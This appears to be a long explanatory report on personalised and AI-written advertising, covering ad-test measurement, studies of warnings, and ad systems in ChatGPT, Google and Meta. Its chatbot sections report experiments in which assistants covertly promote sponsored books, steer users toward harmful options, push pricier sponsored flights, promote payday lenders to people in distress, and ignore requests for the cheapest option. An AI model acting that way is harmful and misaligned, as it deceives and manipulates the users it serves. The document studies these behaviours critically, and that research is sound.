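Burtch and colleagues consider the imbalance in A/B tests intentional, since an advertiser usually wants to know which campaign will do better once the algorithm has chosen who sees each ad. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) likewise tells marketers that they can keep using A/B tests to predict which ad will perform best on the same platform with the same settings, but shouldn't conclude that people found the winning ad more persuasive. Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can largely avoid the imbalance by keeping every setting fixed,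 including where the ads appear, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions.

Another solution is for researchers to do the random assignment themselves instead of relying on the platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 US Facebook users to install a browser extension. For some users, it replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. For a control group, it replaced each ad with itself, so that any technical side effects would be the same in both groups. Clicks on ads fell by a quarter of a standard deviation when people saw ads meant for others. After 19 weeks, these users were also spending 13% less time on Facebook.

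This is much stronger evidence that fitting ads to people changes their behaviour, though it concerns targeting and delivery, and the researchers didn't personalise the ads' wording. The listed outcomes don't include purchases. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take the fall in clicks as a sign that targeting gives people ads that suit them better. That may often be right, but as the overdraft example showed, a click can also be a mistake. Users also didn't value Facebook less when it showed them other people's ads, as the payment they wanted for giving it up for four weeks stayed about the same.

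### When AI writes the ads

Matz and colleagues needed professional designers to make two sets of ads. Writing a separate ad for each person was impractical until language models could do it. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), which Matz wrote with other co-authors, tested ads that ChatGPT wrote for 297 people using their personality scores from earlier surveys. The ads were for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers, and the paper compared them with ads ChatGPT wrote from a generic prompt. Personalised messages generally did better than the alternatives across the paper's four studies, but these were surveys, and later work has found that the advantage depends on the trait, the audience and the measure.

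Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to write one-line phone ads for people high in openness or high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad). Four hundred people then rated the ads on a five-point scale. People high in openness gave the AI's openness ad 4.14, while other people gave it 3.71. People high in neuroticism rated the neuroticism ad lower than other people did (3.84 compared with 4.00) and said they were less likely to buy the phone, but neither difference was statistically significant.

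Neuroticism is the trait closest to a vulnerability in this research. Meguellati and colleagues suggest, as a way to explain the result for it, that anxious people may become more cautious when an ad touches on their anxieties. If so, exploiting a weakness is harder than writing an ad about it. But one line about a phone is a weak test of what an ad for a loan or a burglar alarm might do. The result for openness is also hard to interpret because it compares different people's ratings of the same ad, and people who enjoy novelty may simply like phone ads more.

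The findings are less encouraging for advertisers when studies measure whether people click, buy or give. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested AI-written ads in a survey and on a live advertising platform. The ads that people rated highly in the survey didn't reliably do well on the platform. Personalised wording didn't consistently increase engagement there, and it reduced engagement for some demographic groups.

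The personalised wording did shift delivery towards the intended group, by up to 8%, although nobody had told the platform to target that group. An ad that mentions retirement, for example, may reach more older people because the system predicts that they will respond. El Fraihi and colleagues also found that the platform generally charged less to show personalised ads. An advertiser may therefore have a reason to personalise its wording even if the wording persuades nobody. Because the wording affects who sees an ad, it is hard for researchers to vary the text and the audience separately.

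Personalised video has done better, at least on first viewing. In a study in *Frontiers*, Kapoor and Kumar (2025) worked with a brand that sells environmentally friendly products and sent ads to customers on WhatsApp. Some customers received a video in which an AI avatar spoke a message based on their purchase history, while others received a personalised picture with text or a generic video, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2025). The marketing team controlled what the messages said, so the AI made the videos but did not decide how to persuade customers. Click-through rates improved, but MIT IDE notes that each customer saw only one ad and that the novelty of a talking avatar may explain the improvement.

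Sales are a harder test. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 that added generative AI to seven parts of a large online retailer's service, involving millions of users and products. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%. Chatbots did well and search improved somewhat, but personalisation "fizzles", according to a press headline listed in Columbia Business School's *GenAI Adds ~$5 per Customer in Annual Sales* (2025).

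Results for charitable giving are also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of AI-written appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals fitted to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. This is another reason to distrust comparisons between matched and mismatched ads, since part of the gap may come from mismatched ads doing worse than generic ones.

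So far, AI seems to have improved advertising more by writing better ads for everyone than by writing a different ad for each person. AdLlama raised clicks on Facebook without tailoring ads to individuals. In a further experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, 59.1% of 800 participants preferred untailored phone ads made with 2025 AI models to ads made by people. The experiment used only one pair of ads for each of four sales techniques, so the size of the advantage may differ for other ads. The AI had no significant advantage with ads based on scarcity, such as limited-time offers, which many participants distrusted regardless of who made them.

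These results may not last, because several of the experiments used models that are now years out of date and personalised with very little information, such as a single trait, an age group or a list of past purchases. ChatGPT's memory can hold far more about a regular user. We can infer little from the weak effect of knowing that someone is open to experience about what a newer model could do if it knew that she was lonely and worried about money.

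### Why clicks and averages can mislead

Clicks and purchases don't always change together. In the beauty campaign, 0.33% of the women clicked whether or not the ad matched their personality, so anyone who measured only clicks would have concluded that matching did nothing. Clicks can also rise without any increase in sales. Suppose a shoe shop shows a generic ad 10,000 times and gets 300 clicks, and 5% of the people who click buy a pair, which makes 15 sales. A personalised headline gets 400 clicks, but the extra visitors are mostly curious, so only 3.75% of all those who click buy, and the shop still makes 15 sales. If the platform optimises for clicks, it will favour the personalised ad and report a 33% improvement in clicks, even though sales are unchanged.

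Counting purchases doesn't fully solve this, because some buyers would have bought without the ad. Meta's A/B tests count only purchases that the platform can link to an ad. Its Lift tests count every purchase, both in the group that gets the ad and in the group that doesn't, so they measure how many purchases the ad caused. Statistical adjustments are a poor substitute for withholding the ad at random. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) checked several common methods against 15 randomised experiments on Facebook and found that they overestimated the ads' effects. In half of the experiments, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

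An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a bookmaker has 10,000 customers, and 200 of them are trying to stop gambling. Its standard message leads to the same betting rate in both groups, with 5% of the 200 and 5% of the other customers betting on the evening it is sent. A personalised message slightly annoys most customers but strongly tempts the 200.

| | Bets after the standard message | Bets after the personalised message |
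|---|---|---|
| 9,800 ordinary customers | 490 (5%) | 461 (4.7%) |
| 200 customers trying to stop | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
| Total | 500 | 501 |

A researcher who compared only the totals would report that personalisation had no effect, although it quadrupled betting among the people it could hurt most. A system that chose a message for each person would get 530 bets by targeting only those 200 people. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly singled out 2% of its users.

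The example shows why the small average effects in this research are only weak reassurance, though it isn't evidence that real ads have such effects. A sample of 400 people would contain about eight of these customers, too few to detect even a fourfold increase. None of the experiments in this section recruited people because they were addicted, in debt or grieving. Matz and colleagues chose ordinary consumer products because these were less ethically controversial, and warned that someone could use the same method to aim casino ads at people with traits linked to pathological gambling. It would be hard to test such ads on these people without harming them.

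### What people do when they recognise a tactic

If personalisation works partly because people don't notice it, telling them should weaken it. This expectation usually rests on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In their model, a consumer responds to a sales pitch using what she knows about the product, the seller and persuasion. Once she recognises something as a tactic, its meaning changes for her. For example, a shop assistant's compliment stops being pleasant when she remembers that he works on commission.

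Friestad and Wright thought that people use their knowledge of persuasion to pursue their own goals, and that resisting is only one way they use it. This is less definite than the prediction often attributed to their model, that a message loses its force once its target sees through it. A runner who realises that a shop has noticed her search for shoes may be pleased. The tired, overdrawn woman looking at the loan ad may not notice the tactic or have the energy to think about it, and the model requires both.

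In 2015, Aguirre and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to personalised ads when their data is collected openly or covertly. Sextro (2026), in *Personalization in Marketing Communication*, explains that in open collection a firm makes an effort to tell people it is gathering their data, while in covert collection it conceals this. Aguirre and colleagues found that people were more willing to click on more closely personalised ads when collection was open, but less willing when it was covert, because they felt vulnerable. Signs that they could trust the firm or the website reduced this reaction.

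The participants could react only because they realised what the firm had done, so these results don't show that secrecy backfires when it goes unnoticed. People can tell they have been targeted when an ad closely matches something private, but they may not notice if the ad is slightly vaguer. The shop that hides its pram ads among garden chairs keeps using the data without provoking the reaction. Many of the results also concern whether people said they would click, which may differ from what they do, as El Fraihi and colleagues found with ratings.

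Kim, Barasz and John found in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019) that people particularly object to two practices: using information from outside the website where the ad appears, and inferring something the person never stated. Ads became less effective when an explanation revealed either practice. On a website that people trusted, though, an explanation that revealed an acceptable use of data made ads more effective.

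The explanation "You're seeing this because you looked at running shoes on our site" could therefore help the shoe shop, while "because your shopping suggests that you are pregnant" would probably hurt a pram seller. If companies can choose what to explain, they have a reason to explain only the harmless cases. These results fit Friestad and Wright's model better than the simple idea that knowledge weakens persuasion, because what people learned mattered more than whether they learned anything.

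Telling people that AI made an ad is a different kind of disclosure with different effects. For a thesis, Sextro showed 172 people personalised or non-personalised ads, with or without a notice of AI involvement. People liked the personalised ads more but worried more about their privacy. The AI notice made them like the ads less but didn't increase their privacy worries. Neither personalisation nor the notice changed whether people intended to buy, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

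Meguellati and colleagues also found that people who correctly identified the AI's ad were 21.2 percentage points less likely to have preferred it. But the researchers asked about preferences first, so some people may have guessed that the ad they disliked was the AI's.

Any such reaction may fade. Sextro reports that people's responses to compulsory cookie notices in the Netherlands improved over time, and suggests that people may get used to AI labels in the same way. This makes short experiments hard for a regulator to interpret, because people may come to understand a familiar label better or may stop reading it.

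### A warning that left most of the advantage

The most direct test of warnings uses political ads. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that people judged political ads more persuasive when the ads suited their personality. The study didn't show whether this would continue if people knew the ads were matched to them, so Carrella and colleagues, who include all three researchers, added a warning.

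The researchers took real political ads from Facebook in the UK between 2019 and 2021 and removed the pictures and the advertisers' names. They used a language model to estimate how well each text suited people high or low in openness. All the participants had particularly high or low openness scores. Each person rated fifteen ads, ten of which suited their personality. A popup covered five of those ten until the person closed it. In the later studies it began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale.

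| Participants | Untargeted ads | Targeted ads with a warning | Targeted ads without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

In all three studies, people found the targeted ads more persuasive even with a warning. The warning's own effect was statistically significant only in the last study, and barely so. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, because in every study the likely range of the effect lay within 0.126 points of zero, which they treated as too small to matter.

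That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. The advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.21 points, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as having no practical effect. On average across the three studies, the warning removed about a quarter of the advantage. It is fair to say, as the paper's title does, that warnings failed to eliminate the effect of targeting, but they may have reduced it a little.

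The popup's wording may be partly to blame. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people took it as confirmation that the ad suited them, and "tailored to appeal to you" sounds rather like a recommendation. The researchers had also told participants that the targeting used their answers to earlier surveys. By the standards of Kim, Barasz and John, this is an acceptable use of data, because the participants had supplied the information themselves on the same platform. A warning about something a company had secretly inferred might have provoked a stronger reaction.

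Teaching people about themselves may help more than warning them about an ad. Carrella and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, in which people became better at spotting ads aimed at their personality after receiving information about it. But the experiment measured only whether people detected the targeting, and someone can recognise that an ad is targeted at her and still be persuaded by it.

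The political results may not apply to shopping. In surveys that Carrella and colleagues cite, people object more to personalised political messages than to commercial ones, so a warning on a shoe ad might have even less effect. But a borrower has to pay interest, while a voter loses nothing by rating a tailored message highly, so the borrower may have more reason to take a warning seriously. Participants in the warning studies only rated texts, and the women in the beauty campaign, who did spend money, saw no warning. A study of whether warnings protect buyers would have to show them to people who are spending money, use random assignment that the platform can't disturb, and give the actual reason for the ad, such as a recent overdraft.

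## What changes when the ad is part of a chatbot's answer?

The warnings in those experiments covered finished ads, which people wouldn't mistake for advice. Suppose the overdrawn woman instead asks a chatbot how to get through the week until payday. The chatbot can ask how much she needs and which bills are late. If she says she is embarrassed to call her bank, it can tell her that an online lender won't make her talk to anyone. Unlike an Instagram ad, which makes one attempt based on a guess about her, the chatbot can use what she has just said to change its argument after every reply.

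She has also come to the chatbot for advice. Someone who recognises an ad knows that the seller wants her money, and the persuasion knowledge model assumes that she can take this into account. If the chatbot recommends a lender because the lender has paid, she first has to realise that the advice is also advertising. The answer may not reveal this, because a sponsor can benefit from what the chatbot leaves out, such as a cheaper loan from her own bank. She can avoid a banner by scrolling past it or installing an ad blocker, but neither helps her notice a loan that the chatbot didn't mention.

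A chatbot with no sponsor could use the same questions to find her the cheapest way to pay the rent. Several research groups have tested what happens when someone gives a chatbot a product to sell.

### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. The researchers asked 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who chose without any preference would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

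Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

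| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

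Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34 points. The five models didn't differ significantly, so it seems any leading model of early 2026 could be this persuasive.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. The labels clearly left most of the chatbot's influence in place, though they may have reduced it. The comparison is also slightly weaker than one between groups in the same study, because it uses two studies run about two weeks apart.

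A detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low, given that participants had the labels on their screens. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw which books were sponsored but didn't connect the sponsorship to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly promoting a book isn't bias, in which case the score understates how many people noticed the promotion.

Telling the chatbot to hide its sales pitch made the pitch less effective but harder to notice. Sponsored choices fell from 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance to 21 points above it, and the share of people who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. A company that cared only about immediate sales would therefore have little reason to ask its chatbot to be subtle, though one that feared complaints or a regulator might. Nobody told either group about the sponsors, so the promotion was undisclosed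 even when the chatbot wasn't trying to hide it.

In the transcripts, chatbots instructed to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and were much more likely to link it to what the reader had said she liked. They also added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. Playing down the other books in these two ways was more strongly associated with successful persuasion than praising the sponsored one. A chatbot might tell a reader who wanted a thriller that one was perfect for someone who loves Norway and that another was "slow in places", and both statements could be true. The chatbots rarely invented claims outright. They chose their own tactics, though, so the analysis can't prove which ones changed people's minds.

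Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued their choice about as much as anyone else. The researchers next explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book hardly changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points with the neutral chatbot and by about 5 with each of the persuasive ones.

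Salvi and colleagues call these changes modest. But only about a third had kept their book, so a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The group that had seen labels all along changed as much as the others, which suggests that they hadn't learned from the labels what they learned from the explanation.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they should have suited readers about as well as the rest, and the experiment gives no reason to think that people ended up with worse books. The experiment tests covert promotion. It doesn't test whether a chatbot can exploit personal weaknesses, since nobody asked the chatbots to look for loneliness or debt, and a $7 novel offers little scope for exploiting either. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could match products to people, which might make the promotion even more effective.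 But people may be more careful when they are spending their own money on something expensive.

### Ads based on half an hour of conversation

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did fit the product to the person. They built a copy of ChatGPT in which a language model profiled each user's demographics, interests and personality from at most 30 minutes of conversation. The system sorted each request into one of 576 topics and drew one of ten products for that topic at random to imitate an auction. The chatbot then worked the product into its answer. Someone who asked for travel ideas might get a detailed itinerary for Japan because a Japanese travel brand had been drawn.

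The researchers assigned 179 people to a chatbot without ads, one with unlabelled ads or one with labelled ads. Even with a disclosure on the screen, about half the participants noticed no ads. Many saw the products but didn't think of them as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

People found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, possibly because naming a particular product makes an answer look more specific. When the ads were labelled, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. Once they learned that the chatbot had been putting ads in its answers, they described the practice as manipulative and deceptive.

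These reactions fit Susser and colleagues' view that hidden influence is wrong partly because people would object if they knew about it. But the experiment had no group that saw ads chosen without a profile, so it can't show whether the profile made the ads more effective. It was also small, and it measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases.

People may miss a sales pitch that resembles normal chatbot behaviour. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily objected to obvious commercial agendas and invasions of privacy. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for ordinary help. A few preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting or convenient.

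### Assistants that want the user to choose badly

The sponsored books were no worse than the others. But *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that pushed options the researchers had designed to be harmful. The 233 participants considered imaginary situations, either financial ones such as choosing a product or emotional ones such as handling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. In the financial situations, the bad options included a product that didn't exist and one designed to make the buyer dependent on it.

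Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant, and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a bad option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

With the second assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 62% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. The rates were about the same with the third, at 60% and 42%. With the helpful assistant, the rate was 13% in the emotional cases. The paper gives two figures for that assistant's financial cases, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, both far below 60%. A hidden objective was enough to make an assistant harmful, and a company could add one without experts in psychology.

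Most people still thought the manipulative assistants were helpful, including 87% of those who discussed a purchase with the second one. But in the financial tasks, 13% of people with the second assistant and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted. The list of techniques may therefore have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective.

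This experiment comes a little closer to the exploitation of weaknesses. In the financial tasks, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option (p = 0.03). Unemployed people may have been too, although that result could be chance (p = 0.08). Because Sabour and colleagues examined several traits, even the self-esteem result needs repeating. Participants also lost nothing if they chose badly. The researchers rightly excluded people whose mental or physical health might put them at risk, but this means we learn little from the experiment about the people this kind of assistant could hurt most.

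### Sponsored flights and payday loans

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade, and Sabour and colleagues told theirs to mislead. A real company might give a milder instruction, such as to favour its partners. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23 models acting as assistants on a travel site. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

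Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The customer wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700. The open models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. These rates depend heavily on which language model classifies the replies. Three language models classified the same 1,000 replies from the open models and produced rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. Maier and colleagues report the lowest.

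In another test, the customer asked to book a specific flight that was cheaper than the sponsored one. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored flight in 79 of 100 conversations, and in 71% of those it did not make clear that the airline was a sponsor.

In the test most relevant to the overdrawn woman, a user described being in financial distress, and the researchers had told the models to promote three payday lenders. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 conversations, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Two of the open models came out in 2026, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

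The payday figures may overstate how often the models promoted the loans, because a keyword search counted any reply that mentioned one of the lenders or a "payday loan", including replies that advised against them. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2%, but 30 is too few to establish a rate that low. The models were also explicitly instructed to promote the lenders, so the result shows that they didn't refuse such an instruction when the user was vulnerable, not that they look for vulnerable people to sell loans to.

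GPT-3.5 Turbo took users' finances into account when it recommended flights. It suggested the expensive flight to 10–15% of users with $500 and about 90% of users with $200,000, regardless of the site's commission. However, it promoted payday lenders to people in distress every time.

### When there is no sponsor at all

Assistants can steer people towards expensive products even when nobody is paying them to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI agents access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented users. Each user made the same request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The agents, which had not been told to consider wealth, then recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options.

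Eight of the 13 agents recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. On average, agents showed wealthy users flights that cost $85 more, and poor users flights that cost $51 less, than the flights they recommended when they knew nothing about the user.

That isn't necessarily against anyone's interests, since a rich traveller may well prefer a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show harm. The failure was clearer when users asked for the cheapest option and some agents still acted on what they had inferred. When asked for the most affordable fare, one agent that had found three emails about finance answered with a $601 business-class ticket, although the list included a $91 seat.

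The agents often didn't need a profile, because unrelated emails gave them enough information. Hiding one kind of information could also make the problem worse. When the researchers blocked GPT-5.5 from seeing users' employment, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, probably because it relied more on the remaining financial details. Blocking the financial details removed most of the gap for flights. Ad systems have the same difficulty with sensitive data columns, but the software here works for the buyer.

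### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. In it, the customer asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%, and the OpenAI models never did.

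The table may contribute less than the paper's title suggests, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. A different request with that instruction but no table cut the open models' rate to 2.4%, so most of the protection could come from giving the model a clear rule. Asking it to ignore any instructions to favour sponsors reduced the rate to 3.7%, while asking it to act as an independent adviser left it at 20.1%.

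This takes little effort and is worth trying for flights, where prices are easy to compare. It would help less with novels, because a chatbot could put its caveats about the other books in the table. It may not help the overdrawn woman either. A table of three payday lenders would show her the cheapest, but she might need to know that her bank or a charity has something better. Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and doubt that someone in financial distress can shop around.

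### How ChatGPT's ads work

In these experiments, the sponsor's interests or the user's wealth affected the answer itself. OpenAI says its ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, and by the end of August it had added eight more countries and 31 European markets, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*. The ads are for adults on the Free plan and Go, a cheap paid plan.

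OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, says ads run on separate systems from the chat model and appear below the answer with a label. The company is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT creates an image. Advertisers can't alter or rank the answers, and ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user asks about it. If this is accurate, the 61.2% figure from the book experiment doesn't apply to ChatGPT's ads. The closest comparison is the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, which had little effect.

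People seem to prefer an ad at the end of a chatbot's answer when they know it is an ad. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues collected 18,576 human judgments of chatbot answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. Labelling the ad shifted people's preferences towards the end position. The more visible positions tended to be less popular, so a company that wants its ads to be noticed has a reason to put them where users like them less.

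Even when ads are kept out of ChatGPT's answers, the answers can affect which ads appear, because the ad system uses the current conversation, including ChatGPT's replies. If the woman asks about her overdraft and ChatGPT explains short-term loans, a loan ad underneath can closely match the explanation without having influenced it. OpenAI states that an ad isn't a recommendation, but some people may take it for one.

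The system also has the same kind of goal as Instagram's ad auction. It selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can now have it optimise for conversions as well as clicks. It may therefore learn, in the same way, to favour ads that lead to purchases people later regret.

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. Its examples don't include debt, and financial companies can advertise if they meet its criteria. The rule is also about where ads appear, so a user who tells ChatGPT she is depressed shouldn't see an ad in that conversation, but OpenAI's help page doesn't rule out using what she wrote to choose an ad beside a different conversation a week later.

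OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). These are the company's own figures, and people may leave an ad alone because they like it or because they haven't noticed it.

### Past chats, contact lists and other websites

Accounts of how ChatGPT's ads are chosen differ, partly because the method depends on where the user lives. OpenAI has said since the launch in February that it matches ads in the US to past chats as well as to the current topic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats "doesn't come into it, at least not yet", which isn't true in the US.

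When personalisation is on, the system can use past chats, saved memories and the ads a user has clicked on or hidden. The study of ChatGPT's memory found that such memories included notes about loneliness and money troubles. Users can turn personalisation off, delete the data used for their ads, or check why they are seeing a particular ad. They can also avoid ads without paying if they accept lower usage limits on ChatGPT.

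Advertisers can use their own data to target ads too. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes two campaigns that the news site 404 Media ran to see how the system works. An advertiser can describe the conversations in which it wants its ads to appear, and 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy. Advertisers can also upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't tell the advertiser which people it has matched.

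OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires a list to match 25,000 users before an advertiser can aim ads at the people on it. Cox writes that the list must have more than 25,000 entries, but a list of 30,000 addresses with only 10,000 matches wouldn't qualify. The minimum prevents an advertiser from singling out one person, but it wouldn't stop a large lender from uploading a list of its past borrowers.

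Advertisers can use lists of fewer than 25,000 users only to keep people from seeing an ad. OpenAI originally blocked these smaller lists altogether, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences*. The change could protect people, for example if a lender excluded customers who were already behind on their payments.

These lists seem inconsistent with OpenAI's explanation to users. The help page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" in passing, but its description of the data used for ads refers to "information that stays within ChatGPT" and leaves out uploaded contact details. A user who relied on that description wouldn't know she might be seeing an ad because a shop had given OpenAI her email address.

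OpenAI can also learn what people do on other websites. In the technical analysis *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, independent security researcher Buchodi (2026) traced code that advertisers install on their own sites. The code sends OpenAI an identifier tied to the visitor's ChatGPT account, along with details of the page they are viewing. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and found the code on 1,029 web addresses. The test shows that OpenAI can link a visit to an account. It doesn't show that OpenAI uses the visit to choose ads, since companies also use such code to count sales.

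### Why "generic" ads in Europe still depend on the person

Part of the answer is in OpenAI's privacy policy for the EU. In *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), Cornelißen finds from the policy that OpenAI receives data, such as information about purchases, from advertisers and other partners, and uses it partly to make ads more relevant. This, too, conflicts with the claim that the information stays within ChatGPT.

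Under the policy, personalised ads can draw on past chats and require the user's consent. "Generic" ads don't require consent, and OpenAI bases them on the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. Cornelißen points out that reports saying ads don't use chat histories are correct only for generic ads.

As of late October 2026, personalised ads weren't yet available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to OpenAI's help page, so users there should get only generic ads for now. OpenAI also tells advertisers to avoid using uploaded contact lists there until personalised ads become available. The exception doesn't cover the UK, which is outside the area.

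"Generic" is a misleading name, though. If the overdrawn woman lives in Berlin and asks ChatGPT about her overdraft at 11.40 pm, a generic ad can depend on her question and the hour, the two facts that make her vulnerable. An ad system with no earlier data about her can still reach her at a bad moment, because she has just described it. Leaving out her history gives her useful protection from ads based on what she said last month, but for someone in sudden trouble the current conversation may be the most revealing data.

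### Ads in Google's and Meta's assistants

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the companies' official documents and finds that the industry is similarly cautious, with clearly labelled ads in separate units. Google goes further than OpenAI in where it puts ads. The paper reports that Google can show them above, below or, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. These ads come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns and compete in Google's existing auction. Microsoft's Copilot also draws on existing campaigns.

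Neither company lets advertisers bid separately for space in these AI products, so a shoe shop that set up an ordinary search campaign may find its ads inside an AI-written answer without choosing to advertise there.

For Meta AI, the same comparison lists a shopping mode and the personalisation of ads across Meta's apps. This personalisation means that a conversation can be commercially useful even if it contains no ad. Someone might tell Meta AI about a break-up, get a kind, unsponsored reply, and later see an ad on Instagram that reflects what she said. The ad's label would show that a company had paid for it, but not that the conversation had helped to choose it.

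## Why is hidden personalisation the harder case?

Someone who doesn't know that Meta used her Meta AI chat about a break-up to help choose an ad can't complain about it, and nobody she might turn to knows either. Hiding the personalisation makes harm harder for her to notice and for anyone else to prove, though it doesn't always make an ad more harmful.

### Four things she may not know

A company can hide that something is an ad, that a system tailored it to the person seeing it, which of their traits or states it was tailored to, or what the system was designed to maximise. Hiding each of these facts weakens a different safeguard.

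| What she doesn't know | Example with a loan | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an ad | A lender pays someone to post about the quick loan that saved her weekend | Being sceptical of a seller |
| That it was fitted to her | She assumes everybody is seeing this loan ad | Comparing it with what others see |
| Which trait or state it fits | She knows the ad is personalised, but not that it depends on her overdraft | Complaining, and hurting the lender's reputation |
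| What the system maximised | She doesn't know if it was seeking clicks, loans or loans that people could repay | Proving what the company was doing |

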